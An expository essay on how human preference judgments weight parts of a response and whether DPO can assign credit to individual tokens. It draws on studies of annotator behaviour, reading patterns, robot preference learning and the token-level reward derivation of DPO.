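When a computer can check the final answer, researchers can measure a segment's effect without asking people for their preferences. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *FORKGRPO* for a language model solving grade-school mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution, and the researchers picked several points along it. From each point, they had the model write eight endings, and they scored each ending +1 if its final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The average score estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that point. The change in average score from one point to the next estimates the effect of the segment between them.

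Suppose six of eight endings that start before a segment are right, but only three of eight that start after it are. The average falls from 0.5 to −0.25, so the segment lowered the expected result by 0.75. The original solution may still reach the right answer, because the model can recover from a bad step. If it does, anyone labeling preference pairs by correctness would treat the whole solution, including that segment, as the chosen response.

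During the first ten training steps, about 1 to 5% of segments in successful solutions lowered the expected result, while about 8 to 38% of segments in failed solutions raised it. On these problems, helpful segments in failed solutions were much more common than harmful segments in successful ones.

Some of that difference arises because the last segment of a successful solution ends at the maximum score of +1, so it can never count as harmful. The estimates are also noisy. When Jia and colleagues compared estimates from eight endings with estimates from 32, the two agreed on the direction of the change in 92.3% of cases. The 7.7% disagreement rate is larger than the 1 to 5% found with this method, so the exact size of the 1 to 5% figure is uncertain.

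The low rate still makes sense for mathematics. A single wrong step often ruins a solution, so a solution that reaches the right answer can contain few harmful steps. An answer about backing up photos can contain far more, because an annotator may prefer it despite a false claim. The 1 to 5% rate is therefore probably a low estimate for open-ended answers. For preference pairs that set correct solutions against incorrect ones, the rate suggests that DPO's equal treatment does more damage in the rejected response.

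### Whether people find faults because someone asked them to

The counts based on highlighting share a weakness, because people asked to mark what they dislike will mark something, even in an answer they would otherwise have accepted without complaint. The 4.7 disliked spans per response might therefore be mostly passages that had no effect on the choice.

Some evidence supports this suspicion. Wu, Hu and colleagues noticed that when workers marked fewer than five words as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, most of these marks either covered text with very little information or came from workers being very careful or strict. They removed these short marks before counting, so the 48% does not include them, but strict workers presumably marked longer passages too. In the December 2025 study, annotators marked nine disliked spans for every liked one, although the instructions asked for both.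 People probably expect competent text and see no reason to highlight it, so the answers likely contained more good passages than this ratio suggests.

The time annotators took suggests otherwise. Marking spans and comparing the answers took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for comparing the answers alone. In the extra 36 seconds, annotators highlighted about ten spans and gave reasons for them. If they had been searching for faults they would normally have missed, the task should have taken much longer. It seems more likely that they marked things they had noticed anyway while reading, though some may have made the final choice faster because they had already decided while marking.

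Agreement between people is also evidence that they did not invent the faults. When two of the 2023 workers checked the same answer, they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence contained irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent material. They marked about half of all sub-sentences, so random marking would have produced about 50% agreement. They agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Yet they rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the negligible overlap between marked spans in the later study does not by itself mean that the faults were imaginary. However, the 2023 workers had passed a qualification test and received regular feedback from the researchers. They may have agreed because they had learned the project's standards, which ordinary users might not share.

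The video comparison is less open to the objection, because an annotator who is too eager to find flaws will find them in both clips. Wu, Kag and colleagues also tested whether judging segments changed people's overall verdicts. They turned the segment labels into one label per video by majority vote and trained a model on those labels. It performed almost the same as a model trained on ordinary whole-video labels, with a visual quality score of 0.342 against 0.341. Judging each second apparently did not change which video annotators thought was better. The test does not show whether a viewer of the full clip would have cared about every second judged worse.

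The objection does not apply to the mathematics result, which involved no annotators. The rate of harmful segments in successful solutions was low there, so disliked passages in preferred responses are probably common in open-ended answers and much rarer in solutions that a computer can check. But the objection does undermine any attempt to infer importance from the number of marks. An annotator who highlights five passages may have cared about only one of them when choosing, because some faults matter far more to people than others.

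## How people weigh the parts of an answer

People rarely give every fault in an answer equal weight. A fault's weight here means how much it changes a person's overall verdict, unlike a token weight, which is a number in the loss. Researchers can estimate these weights by comparing the faults in many responses with the overall verdicts people gave.

### Which errors lower a rating

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used regression to estimate how much each of ten types of error lowered people's ratings of a text. They gathered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models of the time. One group of crowd workers marked which types of error each text contained, and a different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

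Of the ten types of problem, refusing a reasonable request had the highest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the user's request) had much lower weights. Four types, including harmful content and poor grammar, had a weight of zero.

The researchers report that the four types with zero weight were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of the texts. Their regression method, the Lasso, sets a weight to zero unless the factor improves the predictions enough to outweigh a penalty, so the zeros don't mean that people tolerate harmful content. In the usual form of the Lasso, with their penalty of 0.01, an error found in 1% of texts has to lower the average rating by about one point before it gets any weight.

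The low weight of factual errors is harder to interpret, because raters may have noticed the errors and not minded them much, or may not have noticed them at all. The workers who marked errors had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, while those who rated quality only had to say how happy they would be with the response. Even the workers who marked errors agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Unreliable marks bias an estimated weight towards zero, so the true weight is probably somewhat higher.

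The workers who marked errors also gave each text an overall rating. For almost every type of error, their ratings corresponded more closely to the errors than the other group's did. Looking for errors had either made people notice faults they would have missed or made them care more about faults they would have let pass.

### Confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

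| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures leave out refusals. The crowd workers found about three times as many faulty texts among the cautious ones as among the assertive ones, while the researchers found only half as many. The researchers knew what they were testing and don't claim to be unbiased, but their strictness alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The cautious texts had fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

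The weight people give a false claim therefore depends partly on its wording. An annotator would probably have been more suspicious of the false claim in the photo example (C3) if it had begun "I'm not sure, but I think".

More assertive texts also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because better answers may sound more assertive.

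### What makes one summary beat another

Ratings of single texts are only indirect evidence about how people choose between two. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied comparisons directly, using pairs of summaries that OpenAI had released in 2020. For 5,000 pairs summarizing Reddit posts, they recorded features such as length, clarity and the number of invented facts, using GPT-4 to judge those that a program could not count. They then ranked the features with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of each item from its wins and losses against others. Each feature of the preferred summary counted as beating each feature of the other summary, but features that appeared in both were left out.

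The feature people favoured most was serving the same purpose as the original post, such as asking for advice. Clarity, a matching style and fluency came next. Having no invented facts ranked seventh, while having many was the least favoured feature. Having a single invented fact was among neither the ten most favoured features nor the ten least favoured. On this evidence, people don't value complete accuracy very highly, and they mind one mistake far less than several.

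The method is open to a complaint similar to the one about DPO, because if a summary won for its accuracy, its fluency got the same credit. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that equal credit is a strong assumption, though they found that meaningless features added as a test did not rank at the top or bottom. GPT-4 also made mistakes. In a manual check, it was 89% accurate at spotting invented facts.

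The weights also changed with the task. For news articles, people favoured longer summaries that included more of the source material, and off-topic facts made little difference. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports a similar contrast between two later preference datasets. The feature with the largest positive coefficient was educational content in Anthropic's dataset and conveying surprise in a dataset of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes.

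### What people say matters to them

A developer might hope to avoid this inference by asking people what they value. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how well people's general statements about what they value match their particular choices. In late 2023, they asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate the importance of different qualities on a slider from 0 to 100. Participants then talked with language models and scored up to four competing answers to their opening message. Afterwards, they rated how much each quality had mattered in their choice of the best answer.

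In the general survey, people rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 on average. But these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people gave for choosing one answer over another.

Some of the gap may be harmless. Kirk and colleagues suggest it could come from the conversations, the models or the design of the task. Someone who asks for comfort after a death has little reason to choose an answer for its facts, however much they value facts elsewhere. The researchers also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which left little room for differences in detail.

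The reasons people gave afterwards may not be the real ones either. Those reasons correlated strongly with how well people thought the winning model had done on the qualities they cited. Someone who found the winner well written tended to say they chose it for its writing, although the losing answers may have been just as well written.

### When the effects do not add up

Hosking and colleagues' regression gives each type of error a fixed weight and adds up the effects. Real judgments can break this rule.

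One error can make people reject an otherwise good answer. Suppose a response gives excellent advice on caring for a child with a fever and then recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine. Most parents would reject it no matter how much good advice it contained, whereas if the effects simply added up, enough good advice would make up for the dose. The closest case in Hosking and colleagues' data is refusal, where a single sentence can decide the verdict, but a response that refuses usually contains little else to like. The summaries are evidence against the pattern, since one invented fact counted little against them. Whether one error is enough probably depends on the stakes, and a wrong detail in a summary of a Reddit post rarely endangers anyone.

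Other qualities matter only up to a minimum standard. A recipe has to give the oven temperature, but repeating it doesn't improve the recipe. Length seems to work roughly like this. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. Hu and colleagues found that people disliked very short summaries of Reddit posts, but being very long ranked only eighth among the features they favoured. Such a quality can appear to have no weight when both responses already meet the standard. Nearly all the texts in Hosking and colleagues' study were fluent, so fluency could hardly explain why some were rated higher than others.

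Completeness is a property of the whole response. A response that lists the documents needed to renew a passport but omits the fee is incomplete, even if every sentence in it is correct and useful. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that people care about such gaps, since covering very little of the source was among the least favoured features. Self-contradiction is similar, because two sentences can each be acceptable on their own and still be incompatible.

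Comparing two answers can also hide information missing from both. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a French government website where the public had cast over 250,000 votes between pairs of chatbot answers by February 2026. They warn that such votes may fail to capture factual completeness. If both passport answers leave out the fee, the omission doesn't make either look worse than the other.

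### Whether the beginning counts for more

Order may matter too. A reader may forgive a muddled ending if the response opens with a clear, correct answer, but may give up before reaching the answer if the muddle comes first.

Termignon and colleagues say that the early parts of a response sway judgments disproportionately, and they list this among the known biases of preference data. They cite *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025), which put short sentences such as "I am a woman." in front of responses and measured the effect on reward models. One reward model, trained on legal advice from Reddit, scored the version with this sentence above the otherwise identical response about 99% of the time. So a few irrelevant words can sway a reward model. But the result is not evidence that people give too much weight to openings, because no people judged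 the altered responses and Kumar and colleagues didn't try the same words at the end.

Psychologists have long known of a primacy effect in judgments of character. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) recounts a 1946 experiment in which Solomon Asch gave participants a list of words describing a person. The early words affected how participants understood the later ones. Something similar probably happens when people read chatbot answers, though the effect may differ because a set of instructions is very unlike a list of adjectives.

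More direct evidence comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think*, which tracked how 300 people read pairs of responses as they compared them. The screen blurred the text until they moved the mouse over it. On average they skipped 21.7 words of the response they rejected and 15.6 of the one they chose. They rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response and skipped more and more towards the end, so many had apparently decided before they finished reading.

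Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowd workers and tracked their gaze through webcams as they read answers from models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, these workers also paid most attention to the early part of a response, but where they focused depended on the page layout. When two answers appeared side by side, attention in the right-hand one centred on the opening words, while in the left-hand one it centred around the end of the first line and the start of the next few. With short answers, people reached the end quickly and reread.

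The reading data support some bias against endings, because a passage that nobody reads can't affect the choice directly. But they don't show how much weight people give to what they do read, since even a passage they read carefully may make no difference to their choice. None of these studies tested the effect of order, which would require moving the same passage from the beginning of a response to the end and seeing whether people's choices changed. In the photo example, the false claim comes last in the chosen response, while the correct warning (R1) opens the rejected one. An annotator who skims endings could easily miss the claim but would probably read the warning.

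### Unequal moments in robot training

Researchers who train simulated robots met the same problem before DPO existed. People watch two short clips of a robot and pick the better one. The standard model gives each moment of a clip a reward, adds up the rewards with equal weights and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, questioned the equal weights, citing psychological work on how sensitive people are to remarkable moments. A viewer may remember a fall and forget ten seconds of steady walking. They replaced the plain total with

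$$\text{score of a clip} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t$$

where $H$ is the number of moments in the clip, $\hat r_t$ is the reward at moment $t$ and $w_t$ is the importance of that moment. The weights add up to 1. A neural network learns both the rewards and the weights from people's choices, without anyone marking the important moments.

An equal-weight sum can give a robot's fall a large negative reward, but if each reward depends only on the current moment, that penalty stays the same even if the robot later recovers. In Kim and colleagues' model, the reward at each moment depends on everything up to that point, and its weight depends on the whole clip, including what comes afterwards. DPO is between the two, because a token's log-ratio depends on the text before it but not the text after it.

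With human labels, the new model averaged 49.4 on tasks that involved steering a simulated ant through mazes, against 20.2 for the standard model and 24.3 for an equal-weight model whose rewards could depend on earlier moments. The gains were smaller on tasks with a robot arm, where the new model averaged 74.7, against 72.8 for the standard model and 68.7 for the equal-weight model, and the standard model scored higher on one of those tasks. The new model also used a different kind of neural network, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weights alone. A follow-up, *PrefMMT* (2024), also used learned, unequal weights. These experiments make unequal weighting plausible as a model of human judgment, but watching a robot for a few seconds is not much like reading an answer.

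### Two annotators and one false claim

The photo example shows how much a single weight can matter. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, agree about every segment except the false claim. Ana thinks it's a minor slip, but Ben gives it more weight because he once lost a year of photos this way. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity each annotator just adds up the segments.

| Segment | Content | Ana | Ben |
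|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Clear steps | +3 | +3 |
| C2 | Checking the upload | +1 | +1 |
| C3 | False claim | −1 | −5 |
| | **Total for the first response** | **3** | **−1** |
| R1 | Correct warning | +1 | +1 |
| R2 | Vague steps | +1 | +1 |
| R3 | Storage plans | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| | **Total for the second response** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ana has an 82% chance of preferring the first response and Ben has an 8% chance, though they disagree about only 10 of the 120 tokens. If Ben labels the pair and picks the second response, DPO reverses the sign of its update for all 120 tokens. This pushes down the probability of the clear steps, even though Ben liked them as much as Ana did.

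### Whether there is one weighting to recover

If people differ this much, there may be no single set of human weights for a training method to match. Suppose half of all annotators judge like Ana and half like Ben. The first response would win about 45% of the time, which is a score difference of about −0.2 under the Bradley–Terry model. A difference that small would suggest that annotators hardly care which response they get, even though Ana and Ben both care a good deal.

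A small study suggests that people can see the same differences between two responses but care about them to different degrees. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven people compared pairs of responses on individual qualities, such as which one was more specific, and then chose the better response overall. They agreed on the individual qualities 92.3% of the time but on the overall choice only 62.1% of the time. The study covered only 23 pairs, and the researchers picked 21 of them because AI judges disagreed about which response was better, so it can't establish how common this pattern is.

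Cao and colleagues ran the same comparison on a much larger scale with 21 AI judges. Each judge's estimated weights were stable from one half of the data to the other but differed considerably from those of other judges. The judges also sometimes perceived the responses differently. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

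A person's own weights may also be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't express a genuine preference. In the PRISM data, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of those pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

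The greeting is an extreme case because it contains hardly anything to have a preference about. A slider score can also drift by 15 points without changing which of two responses the person would choose. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judgments are probably stable when one response is clearly better. They worry more about questions of value, and about words like "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another.

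There is also evidence that people share some preferences. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that a small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation in human choices and generalizes across topics. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, people largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter. They were far more divided on whether a model should reflect their values, rating the importance of this at 54 on average, with a wide spread.

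The objection therefore counts against any method meant to find the one correct weight for each passage. It does little to justify equal weights, since none of these studies found people who weigh every part equally. Ana and Ben disagree about how bad the false claim is, but both would prefer the response without it.

### Weights that training should not copy

Even a weighting that everyone shared could be wrong. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more when the text sounded confident. A training method that perfectly recovered the weights behind such judgments would learn to penalize false claims only lightly when the model sounds sure of them. There is some evidence that training already has this effect. At similar quality ratings, Llama 2 13B, which had been trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive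 than the other models in the study. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

The weights people apply may differ from the ones they would apply if they knew the facts and had time to think. Ana's −1 for the false claim could mean that she understood the risk and still thought clear steps mattered more. A developer would need a good reason to overrule that preference. But she may also have believed the claim or skipped the last sentence. In that case, the −1 is a mistake by her own standards, and she would change it once she learned what happens to the photos.

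Readers sometimes have good reason to give style heavy weight. Clear instructions are more useful than vague ones, so a reader who rewards clarity is rewarding usefulness. But readers can go wrong when they use style to judge a quality they haven't checked, such as when they assume a confident answer is accurate.

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators with an incentive to be careful, or combining several people's judgments. Careful annotators would catch more of the errors, but combining judgments won't correct a false claim that everyone believes. If Ana doesn't know that deleting a photo from her phone also deletes the synced copy, analyzing her choice won't reveal that fact, so someone has to check the claim itself.

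## Whether DPO can infer which parts mattered

Suppose annotators do notice the false claim in the photo example (C3) and hold it against the response. Defenders of DPO can then reply that a dataset contains thousands of labels on responses that mix good and bad segments in different ways, so training could separate the segments that earned the preference from those that counted against it. Researchers call this credit assignment.

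To infer which parts of a response mattered, DPO must be able to represent a different reward for every token, which is a mathematical question. The preference labels must also contain enough information to set those rewards, which depends on the data.

### A reward for every token

The original derivation of DPO gives each response a single reward. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues instead start from a reward for each token. Let $s_t$ be the prompt and the tokens before position $t$, and let $r(s_t, y_t)$ be the reward for writing token $y_t$ there. The Bradley–Terry model applies to the sum of the token rewards. Training still maximizes the total reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

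A token earns its own reward, but it also affects what is likely to follow. The derivation accounts for this with a value, $V(s_t)$, which is the most a policy can expect to earn from that point to the end of the response, after subtracting the penalty. The value is 0 once the response has ended. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\; e^{\left[r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]/\beta}$$

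and taking logarithms gives the implicit reward of a single token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Adding these up along a response cancels every value between the first and the last, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last value is 0. The first depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the two responses are compared, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did in the original derivation. This leaves the ordinary DPO loss, with a coefficient of 1 on every token.

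In the photo example, suppose C3 reads "Deleting from the phone never affects the synced copy", and the annotators' dislike amounts to a reward of −1 on the last word, where the claim is complete. After "phone", the reference model writes "never" with probability 0.1 and "also" with probability 0.9, and it always finishes the sentence the same way. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value is about −0.01 after "phone", −1 after "never" and 0 after "also".

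The implicit reward of "never" is therefore −1 + 0.01, or −0.99. On the last word, the value rises from −1 back to 0, which cancels the reward of −1 and leaves an implicit reward of 0. The penalty has moved from the end of the claim to the word that made it false. The best policy writes "never" about five times in a million instead of one time in ten.

### What DPO can express

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any reference model and any positive $\beta$, DPO's implicit rewards can represent every possible set of token rewards, up to shifts of the form

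$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\Phi$ (phi) assigns a number to each stretch of text, and assigns 0 to finished responses. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had proved in 1999 that such shifts leave the best policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues add that they also leave the predicted preferences unchanged.

The proof follows mostly from the formula for the implicit reward. Given any token rewards, one can compute the values backwards from the end of each response and use them to build the best policy. This policy's implicit rewards differ from the original rewards only by the change in value at each token, which is a permitted shift.

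Because a token's reward can depend on everything before it, DPO can also represent judgments that a fixed score for each sentence can't. In the example of the child with a fever, the penalty for the wrong dose can be large enough to cancel any amount of good advice before it. A sentence can also get a lower reward for contradicting an earlier one. DPO can even penalize an omission, because the token that ends the response can have a low reward if the passport fee hasn't been mentioned by then.

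Equal coefficients therefore don't limit what DPO can express. But the theorem applies to an ideal policy that can assign any probability to any token, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right policy. Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO always fits the token rewards of some reward function, and that the training data determine how close those rewards are to the true ones.

### Planted errors in Reddit summaries

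Rafailov and colleagues also looked at the token rewards of Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model they had trained with DPO on the dataset of Reddit summaries. In one post from outside the training data, someone had told an interviewer they expected a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and had then received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, and computed the implicit reward of every token in both versions.

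The altered salary and job level stood out in the token rewards, while the rewards of the other tokens stayed much the same. The first error didn't spoil the scoring of everything after it, which is the more interesting result. In two other examples, the words that stood out were a "busted knee" in a summary of a post about shin splints and an "iPhone" in a summary of a post about choosing a video camera. No one had marked individual words in the training data, so the model must have learned to distinguish them by training on labels for whole summaries.

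Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies. They show three examples and don't report how often the method fails. The planted errors were also easy to detect, since each contradicted a post that the model had in its prompt. By contrast, to penalise the false claim about synced photos, a model would need to know how the service works. The examples show that DPO can sometimes assign credit to the right words, which refutes the strongest version of the complaint, but not how reliably it does so.

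### What preference pairs can reveal

The photo example shows when labels are enough. Ana's scores were +3 for the clear steps, +1 for checking the upload and −1 for the false claim. In an alternative, all three segments score +1. The rejected response scores 1.5 in both cases.

| Response | Total with Ana's scores | Total with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| C1 + C2 + C3 (the chosen response) | 3 | 3 |
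| C1 + C2 (the same response without the false claim) | 4 | 2 |
| R1 + R2 + R3 (the rejected response) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Labels on the original pair can't distinguish between the two sets of scores, because both sets predict that the chosen response wins about 82% of the time. A single label only suggests which total is larger, and even a thousand labels would only show that win rate.

Suppose the data also included a pair that differs only in C3. The response without the false claim should win 73% of the time under Ana's scores and 27% under the alternative, so a few dozen labels would usually show which scores are right. The win rate would also show roughly how bad the claim is. DPO's updates would target the false claim, because the 50 tokens that begin both responses cancel and the loss acts only on the tokens of C3 and the choice to stop after C2.

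Nobody has to construct such a pair on purpose. If some annotators compare the full response with the rejected one, and others compare the shortened response with it, Ana's scores predict that the full response will win 82% of the time and the shortened one 92%. The gap between those rates implies a score of −1 for C3, even though no annotator compared the two versions directly. Whole-response labels can work like simultaneous equations, each covering a different combination of segments.

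Estimating C3's score with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 20 labels on the direct pair, but about 170 split evenly between the two indirect pairs. Preference datasets rarely contain many labels for the same prompt, so most of the evidence about C3 would have to come from similar claims in answers to other questions. To use that evidence, the model has to generalise from those claims to C3.

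The method fails if C3 always appears with C1, so that every response that gives clear steps also makes the false claim. The labels then depend only on the sum of the two scores, which is 2 under both sets, so no number of pairs can distinguish +3 and −1 from +1 and +1. The two sets score a response differently only if it gives clear steps without the false claim, and the data contain no such response.

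Even when the data don't show which segments mattered, training still produces a policy. All the log-ratios start at 0, and the coefficients for C1 and C3 are equal and positive, so the most direct way to lower the loss is to make both segments more likely. Unless other prompts counteract this, the false claim becomes more likely along with the clear steps.

Perfect overlap is probably rare, but partial overlap can be nearly as bad. If 95% of responses with clear steps also contain the false claim, most of the evidence against the claim has to come from the other 5%. The Olmo 3 pairs had a similar problem, because their labels rewarded the larger model's readiness to give in to users along with its better answers.

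*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, states the conditions more generally. To measure what a step contributed, researchers can return to the exact situation before it, try both the step and an alternative, continue each under the same conditions, and compare the average results. Without such comparisons, they may not be able to tell from records of what happened whether the step even helped or hurt.

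Zhang's proof uses an agent that always succeeds and takes an action exactly when some hidden condition holds. The records look the same whether the action prevented failure in those cases or had no effect there but would have caused failure in all the others.

An ordinary chat answer is an easier case, because the situation before a token is just the text so far, which the model has as input. Two responses that start with the same text and then diverge come close to the comparison Zhang describes. But Zhang also considers ratios between policies, such as DPO's implicit rewards, only proxies for credit until someone checks them against such comparisons.

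### Why token rewards are not unique

Because of the shifts in the theorem, even unlimited data on every possible response would leave the token rewards partly undetermined. For example, we can shift Ana's scores for the chosen response by setting $\Phi$ to 2 for the text that ends after C1 and to 0 at the start and after the other two segments.

| Segment | Original reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
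| C1: clear steps | +3 | +5 |
| C2: checking the upload | +1 | −1 |
| C3: false claim | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** |

Every response that begins with C1 gains 2 points for C1 and loses 2 points for the part that follows. All totals stay the same, so labels on whole responses can't provide evidence for one column over the other. But a reader of the second column would conclude that annotators disliked the advice on checking the upload.

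This ambiguity is harmless because both columns lead to the same best policy. The overlap between C1 and C3 is more serious, because dropping the false claim raises the answer's score under one set of rival scores and lowers it under the other.

The shifts do matter to anyone who uses token rewards to see what people liked. DPO produces one of the many equivalent versions, the one in which each token's implicit reward includes the change in value. That version depends on the reference model as well as on the annotators. In the earlier example, "also" has an implicit reward of about 0.01 when the reference model gives it a probability of 0.9. If the reference model gave "also" and "never" 0.5 each, the implicit reward of "also" would be about 0.07, even though nobody's opinion of the sentence had changed.

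A method that converts implicit rewards into token weights has to accept this convention. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) proposes such a method and acknowledges the problem, but argues that the log-ratio is at least reproducible for a given policy and reference model, and useful in practice.

### Evidence of misplaced credit

Another study of DPO's token rewards was less encouraging than the Reddit summaries suggest. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score each sentence of a response on five qualities, such as correctness and clarity, and trained several reward models on the resulting dataset. They then compared how the models scored the parts of one response. DPO gave high scores to some of the preferred tokens, but it missed others and also gave high scores to dispreferred tokens.

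This is a single response from a paper that proposes an alternative to DPO, so it is weak evidence against DPO's credit assignment, about as weak as the Reddit examples are in favor of it. Other methods also made mistakes in the same comparison. A reward model trained on whole-response scores failed to distinguish between segments at all, and one trained on sentence scores for a single quality missed a redundant sentence. DPO had apparently learned more about the parts than the reward model trained on whole-response scores.

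DPO failed more clearly on a task with checkable answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models to turn questions into SQL database queries. They ran each query to see whether it returned the right records, and paired correct queries with incorrect ones. In one example, a DPO-trained model wrote a query that couldn't run and gave an exceptionally high implicit reward to the incorrect token that caused the error. That token didn't appear in the training dataset.

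As training continued, the model's average implicit reward for the queries it wrote kept rising after their accuracy had begun to fall. The share of queries that couldn't run rose from 2.0% before DPO to 19.6% after it. The model had learned from the preference pairs to score queries like those in the data, and its scores became unreliable when it wrote queries unlike those.

Liu and colleagues then repeated the training with responses that included step-by-step reasoning before the query. The implicit reward now levelled off when accuracy did, and it distinguished correct from incorrect responses better and more consistently. The share of queries that couldn't run fell from 7.6% to 5.1% during DPO.

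This is surprising based on length alone, because the longer responses gave DPO more tokens to sort through when assigning credit. One possible explanation is that written-out steps recur across problems. A step such as joining two tables through a third can appear in many correct responses, which would help training separate it from the rest. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the added reasoning also changed the supervised fine-tuning that came before DPO.

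Zhao and colleagues ranked tokens by the size of their implicit reward, ignoring its sign, at different points in a DPO run. The top tokens early in training overlapped by only 56% with the top tokens late in training. In a separate run using their own method, which learns a weight for each token during training, the top fifth of tokens by weight overlapped by 33.6% between the start and the end. Two randomly chosen fifths would overlap by 20% on average.

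Zhao and colleagues find this partly encouraging. They cite earlier work in which DPO's rewards overweighted punctuation and line breaks, and argue that such noise reflects an early stage of training. In their main run, the ranking grew more similar to the final one during training.

But a ranking can become stable without being correct. Checkpoints tend to grow more similar to the final one as training nears its end, and Zhao and colleagues also used a learning rate that shrank during training, which makes late changes smaller. They compared the model with its own final state and didn't check whether the top tokens were the ones people cared about. Their benchmark gains from weights based on implicit rewards suggest that these rewards contain some useful information, but this evidence is indirect.

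They also found that token rewards varied most where the reference model was least certain about the next token (rank correlation 0.86). A large implicit reward at such a position may therefore mean that the token mattered, or only that its probability was easy to change, and it is hard to tell which by looking at coloured words.

### Learning from totals alone

Reinforcement learning theorists have studied a more general version of the question by comparing learners that receive a reward after every step (process supervision) with learners that receive only one reward for the whole attempt (outcome supervision). *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that under certain conditions the difference in difficulty is fairly modest, although many researchers had assumed that outcome supervision was fundamentally harder.

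Their method looks for step rewards whose sums come as close as possible to the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards in a second set of data, so that any algorithm designed for step-by-step feedback can use it. With high probability, the error in the estimated performance of a policy is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The coverage term $C$ compares the policy with the data. For each action in each situation, divide how often the policy takes it by how often it occurs in the data. $C$ is the largest of these ratios.

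A learned reward could be 2 points too high on an early step and 2 points too low on a later one, and the total would still be right. Jia and colleagues show that it is hard for errors to keep cancelling out like this when different attempts pass through the same situations.

For example, if roads A and B lead into a junction and roads C and D lead out, there are four routes through it, and the data contain the total for each. If the learned reward is 2 points too high on A and correct on B, the totals for A–C and B–C can't both be correct, because the first requires the reward on C to be 2 points too low and the second requires it to be correct. All four totals are correct only if A and B have the same error and C and D have the opposite one. This remaining ambiguity is one of the harmless shifts described above, with $\Phi$ applied at the junction.

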